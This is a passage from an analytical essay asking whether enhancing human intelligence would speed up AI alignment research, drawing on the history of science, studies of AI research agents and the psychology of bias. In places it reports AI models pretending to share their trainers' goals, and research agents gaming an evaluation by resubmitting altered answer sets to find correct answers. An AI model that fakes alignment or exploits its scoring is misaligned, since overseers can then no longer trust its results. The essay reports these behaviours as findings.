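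Output can be more unequal than talent. Herbert Simon described a process in 1955 in which each new success is more likely to go to someone who already has many, so a few people end up with most of the successes even if everyone starts out equal. Science works partly like this, since a well-known researcher attracts better students and more money. To the extent that this process creates star researchers, an enhanced researcher may take a place that someone else would have filled. But the process can't fully explain unequal output, because Olympiad scores predict mathematical careers before they begin.

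### Would someone else have made the discovery?

Scientists who work separately often make the same discovery. The sociologist Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that the history of science contains thousands of such cases, and mentioned a list of about 150 that William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had published in 1922. He thought they suggested that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators turn to the problem. This idea is itself an example, since people had been rediscovering it for centuries. Merton even proposed that all scientific discoveries are "in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

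If that is true, removing any one scientist would delay science but not change where it ends up. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested the idea on more than 40 million journal articles. They looked for papers that had independently displaced the same earlier work, meaning that later researchers cited the new papers instead. They conclude that breakthroughs usually come in groups, as Merton thought. But the discoveries were not independent of one another. If each team independently had a small chance of success, the number of finders per discovery would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups almost never occur. They found a power law instead, with a few discoveries having a great many finders.

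Their measure is fairly rough, since two papers can replace the same reference without containing the same idea. It is also built on an index that *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) criticises because a single missing citation can move a paper from one end of the scale to the other. The index can also miss a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other. Historical lists of multiple discoveries leave out everything that only one person found. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) summarises the views of critics who object that Merton's account does not explain those cases. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) is also doubtful, and prefers to look at individual theorems and the clever people who proved them.

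Even when several people made the same discovery, they were seldom average scientists. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the repeated invention of branching processes, the mathematics of whether a family name or a chain reaction dies out or keeps growing. Irénée-Jules Bienaymé found it in the 1840s, and Francis Galton and Henry Watson found it again in the 1870s. Later it was rediscovered by Ronald Fisher, William Shockley and Stanislaw Ulam, among others, three of the best-known scientists of the twentieth century. Similarly, the person who could have replaced Kurt Gödel as the discoverer of the second incompleteness theorem was von Neumann. In September 1930 he heard Gödel announce the first theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Within three months von Neumann had worked out the second, which says that such a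 system cannot prove its own consistency, and wrote to Gödel, who had already found it.

The replacement can also take a long time to arrive. Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and others later rediscovered them. He had found what we call Ohm's law by 1781, 46 years before Georg Ohm published it in 1827. A similar delay would matter far more to people waiting for a solution to alignment than it did to the history of physics. Merton's condition that enough investigators take up the problem may also not hold for alignment. If Yudkowsky is right that hardly anyone attempts foundational work on it, there may be no second discoverer close behind the first, and one more very able person would count for more than in a crowded field. The same reasoning supports persuading more of today's scientists to work on alignment.

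### When stars die, and when they arrive

The deaths of leading scientists provide a more direct test of what a field loses without them. *Superstar Extinction* studied the co-authors of 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and compared them with similar researchers whose collaborators had not died. The co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8% and did not recover. It fell most among those who worked on topics close to the dead scientist's. Having a collaborator with good connections to funders made no difference. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had lost an "irreplaceable source of ideas".

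The wider field may not suffer when a star dies. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) followed the narrow research areas of 452 star life scientists who died while still active, at a median age of 61. After the deaths, papers by the stars' former collaborators fell by 20.7%, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Much of the new work was important, and the number of papers by non-collaborators in the most-cited 1% rose by about 38%. The new work came largely from scientists outside the area, who worked on its central questions but drew on different earlier research. These outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge the stars, who had mostly not used money or journals to keep them out. In Lab Manager's *New Science Blooms after Star Researchers Die, Study Finds*, Azoulay says of stars that "maybe they tend to overstay their welcome",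 though he does not conclude that they are bad.

Neither study measures what a star contributes over a lifetime. By 61 most scientists have published their main ideas, which remain in the field after they die. Azoulay and his co-authors also warn against applying the later results to fields with a different structure, such as pure mathematics, where research teams are very small. That warning probably applies to theoretical alignment work too. But the results suggest a drawback that is missing from the von Neumann argument. Someone whom everybody considers the cleverest person in the field can discourage others from trying a different approach, which is dangerous if that person is wrong.

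The collapse of the Soviet Union created something close to an experiment in adding talent to mathematics. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated, many of them to the United States. They had worked in near isolation for decades and were strong in different areas from the Americans, so some American specialities gained many new experts and others gained hardly any. Borjas and Doran compared these specialities in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*. Americans whose research overlapped most with Soviet work published less afterwards, were less likely to write an outstanding paper, and more often moved to a lower-ranked university or stopped publishing. The newcomers' papers roughly made up for the decline, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that they greatly increased the total.

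Borjas and Doran attribute this to competition for a limited number of university posts, limited journal space, and readers' limited attention. A government that spent decades producing enhanced researchers would presumably also fund jobs for them, so the limit on posts might not apply, but it is harder to increase readers' attention with money. The study also measures output by counting papers and citations, and a field could learn something profound without publishing more papers. Still, it is the best available test of what happens when a large group of excellent mathematicians arrives at once, and the gain in output was surprisingly small.

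### Talent that already exists

Recruitment is the obvious alternative to cloning, because many people are already as intelligent as the clones would be. A thousand clones of someone at +5 SD would include about 48 who matched the original. The world already has about 2,300 people at that level, so persuading 48 of them, or about 2%, to work on alignment would achieve the same thing without waiting for clones to grow up. Readers of *Taking Clones Seriously* suggested offering top AI researchers a million dollars a year to work on safety, or hiring the best 100 Olympiad contestants every year for 20 years. One complained that the excuses for not acting on earlier proposals to pay for top talent were unconvincing.

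Recruitment also has problems. No test can reliably pick out the 2,300, and many of them live in countries where even Olympiad medallists struggle to build a scientific career. Others have work they prefer. A high salary might persuade a brilliant physicist to change jobs but not to care about the new problem, and Yudkowsky complained that money attracts people who do safe, publishable projects. Cloning would not avoid this difficulty. Another reader guessed that a clone of an alignment researcher would probably share the original's broad interests, such as AI or philanthropy, but not necessarily the interest in AI safety.

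TsviBT's target of +7 SD requires people more intelligent than anyone alive, and recruitment can't supply them. One reader of the post preferred this goal to cloning because clones would join thousands of near-equals, many of them building AI, while a small group far ahead of everyone else would face less competition and could therefore be careful. This is a better argument for enhancement than the one from von Neumann, but it has much less evidence behind it, because every scientist in the historical record falls within the existing range of intelligence.

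## Is alignment research the kind of work that intelligence speeds up?

Olympiad medallists and precocious children went on to do well in fields where colleagues can check a result. Nobody yet knows how to check a proposal for aligning an AI more capable than the people checking it, so the benefits of intelligence in mathematics and engineering may not carry over to alignment.

### Why advocates think the field is short of ideas

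Advocates treat the lack of checks as a reason to want smarter researchers, since people who can't rely on trial and error have to work out the theory first. TsviBT adds that people trying to build AGI are in an easier position, because a failed design usually just performs badly and they learn from it. TsviBT thinks reforming a government is more like alignment, because a country has only one government and it changes slowly. If TsviBT is right, extra intelligence should help alignment more than it helps capabilities research.

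Researchers run experiments on today's AI systems, but advocates doubt that the results apply to the systems that matter. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* acknowledges that AI models have already misbehaved badly, for example by pretending to share their trainers' goals. It calls these cases the easy version of the problem because people could readily verify that something was wrong.

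Some of the questions are also badly defined. People want an AI system to accept correction even when it can predict that the correction will stop it from reaching its goals, but researchers have not agreed on a precise criterion for whether a design meets this requirement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives the example of detecting deception, which requires knowing what a model believes and intends. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents three tests of how AI models reason about such questions, and compares this reasoning to philosophical argument.

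### Einstein as evidence

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that thinking can replace much testing, using Einstein as an example. He worked out general relativity, his theory of gravity, long before anyone could see its effects on satellite clocks. They acknowledge that he had some evidence, but say he found the right answer from "the first quiet whispers from the empirical record".

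Einstein did have very little to go on. Experiments had shown to high precision that all materials fall at the same rate, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts. In 1907 he realized that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. Eight years later he finished the theory of general relativity, and most physicists would agree that few others could have done it.

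He also made serious mistakes. In 1911 he predicted that the Sun bends starlight by about half the amount his final theory gives. A German expedition travelled to Crimea to measure the effect during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and Russia detained the team. An accurate measurement would have contradicted him. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a version of the theory with the wrong equations. Einstein and his friend Michele Besso worked out that it gave only 18 seconds of arc for Mercury, but he kept it for two more years and even devised an argument that the kind of equations he later adopted could not work. When he found the right equations in November 1915, they gave 43 seconds.

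So Einstein needed several attempts, and he could check them against Mercury's orbit. If the world had depended on his 1914 theory, he would have failed. Yudkowsky and Soares ask for people a step or two beyond Einstein, which suggests that they don't think his level is enough. His example can't show that a higher level would be enough, but it does show that a very able person can get by with far less evidence than most scientists need.

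The example also reflects selection bias, since people remember the theorists who turned out to be right. Gunnar Nordström produced a consistent theory of gravity around the same time, and Einstein took it seriously, but it wrongly predicted that gravity does not bend light. Einstein spent much of his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one. More recently, many of the best theoretical physicists of their generation worked on supersymmetry, which predicts a partner for every known type of particle. Many of them expected the Large Hadron Collider to find some of these partners, but so far it has found none. In all three cases, extremely intelligent theorists went wrong or got stuck where experiments could not guide them.

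### TsviBT's case against

The most detailed argument that intelligence would help alignment research less than capabilities research comes from TsviBT, an advocate of enhancement. *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026) collects every plausible reason why enhancement might increase the danger from AI. TsviBT doesn't believe all of them, but says that some "do give me some real pause". Several concern how alignment research is structured compared with capabilities research.

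Capabilities researchers have more to try than alignment researchers do. They can see what current systems do badly, change something and measure whether it helped. Faster chips, better algorithms and findings from neuroscience also help them. Almost any advance may contribute to building some kind of mind, but far fewer contribute to building a safe one. The most important alignment problems mostly appear only in real AGIs, which nobody has yet studied.

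Ideas in capabilities research also build on each other more than ideas in alignment research do. A new training method may work with many existing model designs and datasets, so one discovery creates many new projects. Alignment researchers often make progress by discovering that a whole class of solutions can't work, which is valuable but rules out projects instead of creating them.

This also makes the work harder to divide. TsviBT compares alignment with P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mathematicians have proved that several broad types of argument cannot settle the question. Someone who doesn't know these results will probably spend years on an approach others have already ruled out. If alignment is similar, each researcher has to learn most of the known constraints before starting, and a hundred newcomers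 would largely repeat one another's mistakes.

Finally, TsviBT thinks that alignment depends more than capabilities research does on patience, humility, taste in what to pay attention to, and the mental stability to spend years on strange and frightening questions. It also requires security mindset, the habit of assuming that a system will fail and looking for how, and a willingness to drop interesting or lucrative work that doesn't help solve the problem. TsviBT expects all these traits to correlate less with IQ than technical problem-solving does. TsviBT gives no data for this claim, but it is plausible. The elite graduate students who became scientific leaders stood out more for their working hours and interests than for their test scores.

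TsviBT concludes that alignment research gains mainly from having a larger number of extremely intelligent people, while capabilities research also gains from having more people who are merely quite intelligent. This weakens the case for modest enhancement much more than the case for TsviBT's own target of +7 SD, because raising the IQ of a million children by 10 or 15 points would mostly produce more people who are quite intelligent.

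### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

TsviBT mentions that other skills might limit the gains from intelligence in the way described by Amdahl's law. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that they can share. The same calculation works for research. Suppose a project takes five years of solving technical problems and five years of work that intelligence doesn't speed up, such as waiting for experiments or slowly giving up wrong assumptions. If smarter people solve the technical problems four times faster, that half takes 1.25 years, and the whole project takes 6.25 years instead of ten, which is 1.6 times faster. Even if they solved the technical problems instantly, the project would still take five years, so greater intelligence can at most double its speed.

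In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster:

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share is 4 times faster | That share is 10 times faster | That share takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 2.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 6.9 | 20 |

The share of a field's work that intelligence speeds up matters more than how much faster that work gets. Nobody has measured this share for either field, but if it is 80% for capabilities research and only 50% for alignment research, making people four times faster at that work would speed up capabilities research by 2.5 times overall and alignment research by 1.6 times. Capabilities research would gain more even if equal numbers of enhanced people joined each field.

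The calculation may understate the benefit of raising intelligence, because it assumes that all the slow work has to be done. A smarter researcher might need fewer experiments, as Einstein did, or abandon a wrong assumption in a month instead of three years. The calculation also assumes that today's researchers would eventually finish, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt. If they would never finish the ten-year project, completing it in 6.25 years would be a much larger improvement than saving 3.75 years.

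TsviBT also suggests that other traits might multiply the benefit of intelligence instead of capping it. More ability would then always help. For example, if a researcher's output is ability times patience, doubling ability doubles the output of both a patient person and an impatient one, though the impatient person still produces little.

### The case that alignment is an ordinary young field

Many researchers reject the idea that progress on alignment depends on a genius. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that the field has far more exciting directions than people to work on them. Their team, which includes Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, says it has plenty of ideas but lacks the time to try them, whereas TsviBT says that humanity lacks the ideas.

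Others who take this view in forum debates about enhancement expect alignment to be about as hard as machine learning or physics. They aren't surprised that it remains unsolved, since the field is young and has had small budgets. They would use extra years to add researchers and computing power and to run more experiments. Some add that decades of theory without data from advanced AI systems would produce elegant but wrong answers, which is roughly what seems to have happened with supersymmetry.

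Baig and colleagues report a result that partly fits both this view and TsviBT's. They asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. A field whose experts can't agree on what is worth doing seems to be missing something basic. But some of the disagreements came from people misreading a proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after the researchers discussed their scores in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that people felt strongly about. Ordinary conversation therefore seems to clear up some of the confusion.

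Both sides may be right about different parts of the work. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism took rare ability and only a few people. Rockets took thousands of people, a lot of money and many failed launches, but most of the steps needed less brilliance. Designing training methods and tests for AI models looks more like rocketry, while working out what it would mean for a superhuman system to be safe looks more like Maxwell's problem. Enhancement would help more with defining safety, and the view that alignment is an ordinary field is most convincing for training methods and tests.

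### What AI did for alignment research in 2026

AI provided a partial test of this in 2026. The world suddenly gained much more technical reasoning ability, as it would from a successful enhancement programme, and AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes AI as solving extremely complex mathematical problems "at a remarkable clip".

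AI models also became good at proposing experiments and interpreting the results, a part of research that many people had expected to remain human. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 AI models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data or making a model resist attempts to manipulate it. At least two of 24 human experts also attempted each problem. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so programming skill made no difference. The best human attempt used an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed to match it (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

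The same abilities have already helped with alignment problems that have a clear score. Wen and colleagues set nine Claude agents to work on weak-to-strong supervision, where a small AI model trains a larger, more capable one. The small model stands in for humans trying to supervise an AI smarter than themselves. A score of 0 means the larger model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. The comparison favors the agents, because they worked a combined 800 hours, several times what two people can manage in a week, and started with the researchers' code. Still, several of their successes came from directions the researchers had expected to fail.

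Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports a broader experiment in which Claude looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. It improved the scores for all ten without reducing the models' general abilities. On deception, Claude's methods closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while proposals from six human safety researchers closed 20%. The humans had at most eight hours and could not revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run. Claude's best method beat the best human one by 20%, a much smaller margin.

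In another test, Anthropic asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. These results are useful for the safety of current AI models, and they support the view that much of alignment is ordinary work that goes faster with more labour.

The gains were less reliable outside the original tests. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on a full-size Claude model, the result improved by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also cheated in ways the researchers hadn't predicted. For example, they found correct answers by changing a single answer, resubmitting the whole set and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is moving from inventing and testing methods to designing measurements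 that agents can't exploit. Amdahl's law predicts a similar shift, because the parts of a task that don't speed up take a larger share of the total time as the other parts get faster.

AI models have done worse at work without a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of their problems, the performance of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert level to 0.54 times. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts in the comparison had been able to see their scores. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from random variation. The strongest human researchers first measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

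The models rarely needed new ideas to do well. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI submissions, and it found no components that were new to the literature. It found none in the human submissions either, 72% of which combined published methods. In Anthropic's experiment, 98% of the methods Claude proposed for reducing sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, relied on a single published technique. Owen's early answer to the question in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) is no.

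Choosing what to work on seems to be even harder. *TASTE* turned its researchers' judgments into a test of 92 pairs of safety proposals, in which an AI has to say which proposal the researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little better than guessing, although both were among the best models at other kinds of work. The test is small, so scores could be off by about ten percentage points either way. It also treats the researchers' opinions as correct, so a model that understood alignment better than they did could lose points for disagreeing with them.

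Studies of other fields found similar weaknesses. Hall and Myers compared AI models with a leading political scientist and found that the newest models designed better studies than those he had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models propose research based on what was known in 2025, then compared the proposals with research published in 2026. The models picked similar broad topics but differed widely on specific approaches. This test also penalises good ideas that nobody else has had.

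### From AI models to smarter people

The weak judgment of AI models is poor evidence that enhanced humans would judge badly, because AI abilities are more uneven than human ones. People who are good at one kind of reasoning tend to be good at others, so someone who could solve a famous open problem in mathematics would probably also be fairly good at comparing two research proposals, at least after a year or two in the field. An AI model may be superb at the first and little better than chance at the second. Its developers can train it on millions of problems with checkable answers, but they have no comparable supply of correct judgments about which research matters. In a forum discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that training on one hard-to-verify research task would easily improve performance on others.

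In these results, extra ability quickly produced progress when researchers had a measurement they could trust. When the measurement was flawed, some of that ability went into exploiting the flaws. Enhanced humans would have to use the same measurements. They might be more honest than the agents, but they could still spend years improving a score that has little to do with whether a superhuman AI is safe.

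No comparable breakthrough in alignment theory has yet followed the mathematical breakthroughs. This would be surprising if alignment were a very hard mathematics problem that someone had already stated. It makes more sense if the hard part is stating the problem. But the evidence is only a few months old, and none of these experiments asked AI to find the right statement, so it is too early to conclude that AI can't.

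AI also changes which abilities would be worth enhancing. Suppose that half the time in alignment research goes to technical problem-solving and half to judging what to solve and whether a solution is real. If AI makes the first half almost instant, the field moves twice as fast. Making researchers four times as fast at technical problem-solving would then add almost nothing, while making them twice as fast at judgment would double the field's speed again. An enhanced child born today would probably start research in the 2040s, and by then AI may be doing most of the work that resembles an IQ test.

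## Does higher intelligence stop researchers from fooling themselves?

If researchers can't test a proposal for aligning a superhuman AI before they rely on it, they have to judge for themselves whether it will work. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone alive can do this reliably, which is one reason they want people a step or two smarter than Einstein or von Neumann. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suggest that such people might notice when they were rationalizing a conclusion they already wanted. These people would still make plenty of mistakes, but they would not be systematically overconfident or keep expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

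Yudkowsky and Soares use alchemists as their main example of people who couldn't do this. An alchemist who expected to turn lead into gold may have felt as sure as a modern physicist who can do it by knocking particles out of lead nuclei. Yudkowsky and Soares think these two states of knowledge ought to feel different, and that alchemists missed the difference because they weren't careful or self-aware enough.

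A reader of an online forum asked how augmented people would solve alignment. Yudkowsky replied that they could do it however they liked, once they had stopped expecting things to work that sometimes don't. He added that any group that still needed his hints "should wait and augment harder". Another reader objected that no science has worked this way. Many twentieth-century physicists could not have worked out the basics of quantum mechanics, but they did useful work once someone else had.

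The history of alchemy also fits the argument badly, because the alchemists included Isaac Newton and Robert Boyle. Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy, and Boyle believed he had seen lead turned into gold. Trying to make gold was not foolish given what people knew about matter in 1680, but Newton, who was about as intelligent as anyone in history, never worked out that he was wasting his time. The chemists who gave up the search in the next century were no cleverer than Newton, but they had better methods, such as weighing everything before and after a reaction, and a longer record of failures to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that they consider Newton's level of intelligence too low.

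Psychologists have studied whether people within the ordinary range of intelligence fool themselves less the more intelligent they are, but nobody can run an experiment on people beyond that range.

### The bias blind spot

Most people think they are less biased than others, a tendency psychologists call the bias blind spot. In the first of two studies published in 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich described common errors to 482 students, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate. They asked the students how likely they were to make each error and how likely other students were. Students with higher test scores had slightly larger blind spots.

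West and colleagues also tested some of the biases directly, and the more able students mostly did no better, so their ability mostly didn't justify thinking they were less biased than others. Students who saw themselves as no less biased than anyone else didn't do better either, so admitting to a bias did not help them avoid it.

The *New Yorker* covered the research under the headline "Why Smart People Are Stupid". *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases*, a forum post, objects that this gets the main point wrong, since West and colleagues wrote that most biases weaken as ability rises. The blind spot was an exception, and its link with ability was weak. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares hope for people who can see their own flaws, and extra ability did not help with that within the range West and colleagues studied.

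### Myside bias

Myside bias is the tendency to weigh evidence in favour of what one already believes or wants. Stanovich and West told one group of American students that a German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill people in another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering a ban. They told a second group the same thing about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and said that Germany was considering a ban. The figure was the Explorer's real one in both cases. In the first group, 78% wanted the ban, compared with 51% in the second. Students of above-average intelligence were just as biased as the rest.

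Other experiments gave similar results. When asked to list arguments for and against a proposal, more intelligent people come up with more arguments, but few of the extra ones go against their own position. Stanovich and West also looked at 15 beliefs that people have a stake in, such as smokers' views on second-hand smoke, and found that the more able students were no less biased on any of them. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, which describes this research, calls myside bias "virtually independent of intelligence".

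Intelligence does help when people are told to set their beliefs aside. The argument "All things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health" is logically valid, although its conclusion is absurd. When psychologists tell people to assume the premises of such an argument and judge only the logic, more intelligent people do better. Stanovich, West and their colleague Maggie Toplak conclude that intelligence gives people the mental power to override a belief, but not the awareness that they need to. An alignment researcher whose favourite idea seems to be working has to notice that need without being told.

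Most of these participants were university students, so restriction of range will have weakened the correlations. But it shouldn't reduce a strong correlation to zero, and Stanovich and colleagues report that several were zero.

### Skin cream and gun control

One famous experiment suggested that ability can even make the bias worse. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) divided 1,111 American adults into groups and showed some of them the results of an invented medical study. Of the patients who used a new skin cream, 223 got better and 75 got worse. Of those who didn't, 107 got better and 21 got worse. So 75% of the patients who used the cream improved, compared with 84% of those who didn't, but many people see the 223 and conclude that the cream works.

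Other participants saw the same numbers presented as the results of a study of whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings for some of them, so the correct answer favoured the ban in one version and not in the other. They also gave everyone a nine-question test of numeracy, the ability to reason carefully with numbers.

On the skin cream problem, three quarters of the most numerate tenth answered correctly, and politics made no real difference. On the handgun ban, only 57% of the same group did. People were more likely to find the correct answer when it suited their politics, by 25 percentage points among those who scored three on the numeracy test and 45 points among those who scored seven. That 20-point increase had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true effect could have been small. Kahan and colleagues suggest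 that numerate people check the figures when the obvious answer is unwelcome, but not when they like it.

Most attempts to repeat this result have failed. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one successful independent replication, in Australia, six failures and three mixed results. The failures include a study by Connor, Sullivan and colleagues of 746 Western Europeans' views on immigration. Kahan and Peters had blamed failed replications on small, unrepresentative samples, so Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people from a nationally representative panel, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was good enough.

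The researchers asked questions about gun control and four other divisive topics. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics, and numeracy did not change this gap. More numerate people answered correctly more often, even when the correct answer went against their politics.

Some evidence still points the other way. PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability* describes a survey that followed 1,267 Americans through the first months of the pandemic. But people with higher cognitive ability may be more polarized simply because they know more about what their own party thinks. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports that numerate people judged two invented studies more even-handedly, but could not establish whether these people were less biased towards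 their own opinions. Overall, the evidence suggests that cognitive ability makes people more accurate but doesn't remove their bias.

If a bias stays the same size while other mistakes get rarer, it accounts for a larger share of the mistakes that remain. Suppose someone reads 100 tables whose correct answer is welcome and 100 whose correct answer is unwelcome, and gets 60 and 51 of them right. Of the 89 mistakes, 49 (55%) favor the answer the person wanted. A more able person with the same nine-point gap might get 90 and 81 right. Of those 29 mistakes, 19 (66%) are wishful. The more able person is clearly the better researcher, but a wishful mistake in alignment means believing that a dangerous system is safe, and extra ability reduces those mistakes proportionally less than the others.

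Many other errors do shrink with intelligence. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) notes that people who reason well also score higher on tests of rational thinking. *IQ expectations and choice* reports that men with higher IQs forecast inflation more accurately, and *Looking on the (B)right side of life* (2023) links excessive optimism about money to low ability. In *Born to be Biased*, English people over 50 with high IQs estimated their chances of survival more accurately. Genetic variants linked to IQ also predicted how accurate these estimates were. The University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* treats this as a sign that low ability may cause some of the error. But participants were too pessimistic on average, so the survival estimates are better evidence about accuracy than about wishful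 thinking.

### Pauling and Mullis

Linus Pauling won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1954. From 1970 he promoted large doses of vitamin C to prevent colds, and then to treat cancer. The Mayo Clinic ran two randomized trials on cancer patients and found no benefit. Pauling objected that most patients in the first trial had already had chemotherapy, and that those in the second had stopped taking the vitamin too soon. Kary Mullis, who won the chemistry prize in 1993 for a method of copying DNA, denied that HIV causes AIDS and defended astrology.

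Pauling was also wrong about crystals, on which he was a leading authority, so such people don't go wrong only outside their own field. In the 1980s, Dan Shechtman reported a solid whose atoms form an orderly pattern that never repeats. Pauling insisted that it was several ordinary crystals grown together, and he kept revising this explanation as the evidence against it grew. In 2011, Shechtman won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. He too had refused to give in when colleagues told him he was wrong, so we can't tell from their stubbornness which of the two was fooling himself.

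Cases like these prove that highly able people can deceive themselves, but we can't use them to estimate how common this is. More than 600 people have won a Nobel Prize in physics, chemistry or medicine, and we mostly hear about the beliefs of those who hold strange ones. Even if 20 of them had held views like Mullis's, that would be about 3%, while more than a quarter of American adults say they believe in astrology. To measure the rate, someone would have to ask every laureate the same questions and compare their answers with other people's.

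### Does understanding a danger make it harder to ignore?

TsviBT accepts that very smart people can talk themselves into false beliefs, but argues that self-deception is a matter of degree and has to overcome resistance. People can fairly easily stop worrying about something abstract that may happen in 20 years, but this is much harder with something close and concrete. For example, people rarely jump off a roof because they believe they can fly. How concrete a danger feels depends on what a person understands. A virus is invisible, but anyone who knows how HIV spreads will recoil from a used needle. TsviBT expects smarter AI researchers to see the danger of their own work in the same way.

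Some evidence suggests that understanding a danger helps people avoid it. British doctors gave up cigarettes faster than the general public after research in the 1950s linked smoking to lung cancer. But understanding is not always enough. In 1946, the physicist Louis Slotin was using a screwdriver to hold apart two pieces of metal around a plutonium core at Los Alamos. Another physicist had already died after an accident with the same core, and Slotin knew as well as anyone what would happen if the pieces closed. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.

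*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reviews research on what limits self-deception. People deceive themselves most when the evidence is ambiguous. They can't easily go on believing they are gifted athletes if every race proves them wrong. Alignment theory has a lot of ambiguous evidence and very few tests that can clearly prove a researcher wrong.

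TsviBT's argument is also about noticing danger, and a researcher who is properly frightened of AI can still be wrong about a solution. Fear may make researchers check their work more carefully, but it may also make them desperate to believe they have found the answer.

### Beyond the known range

Yudkowsky and Soares could still be right despite all these experiments, because they expect the change to come at a level of intelligence that nobody has reached. Perhaps people need extraordinary ability to watch their own reasoning closely enough to catch its errors. But a cleverer person can also invent better excuses, which they must then see through. No experiment has shown whether the ability to invent excuses or the ability to see through them would grow faster.

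Unless the link between intelligence and myside bias changes suddenly at higher levels of intelligence, the gain looks small. Suppose intelligence does reduce myside bias, with a correlation of 0.1, which is weak enough for many studies to miss. If this trend continued in a straight line, the average person at +7 SD in intelligence would be 0.7 standard deviations less biased than today's average person. About a quarter of people are already at least that unbiased. With a correlation of 0.3, the average person at +7 SD would be less biased than 98% of people today, but studies with hundreds of students should have detected a correlation that large.

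In that case, it would be easier to look for less biased people among the very able people alive today. Dolan (2022), in *Greater intellectual humility is associated with reduced political myside bias*, describes one trait that recruiters could look for. But they would have trouble relying on a general test, because in Stanovich and West's experiments the strength of a person's opinion predicted how biased they were. Someone who is fair about abortion may still be very biased about their own research. Choosing judges who have no stake in the answer may work better.

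### Training and institutions

Training can reduce some of these biases without making anyone more intelligent. Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Carey Morewedge gave 290 graduate students a single training session on confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. The students also worked through a business case based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, some after the training and others before it. Nobody told them that the case was related to the training. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the bad option that the first impression favoured. Hutmacher and colleagues add that telling people about their bias, or rewarding them for accuracy, reduces motivated reasoning somewhat.

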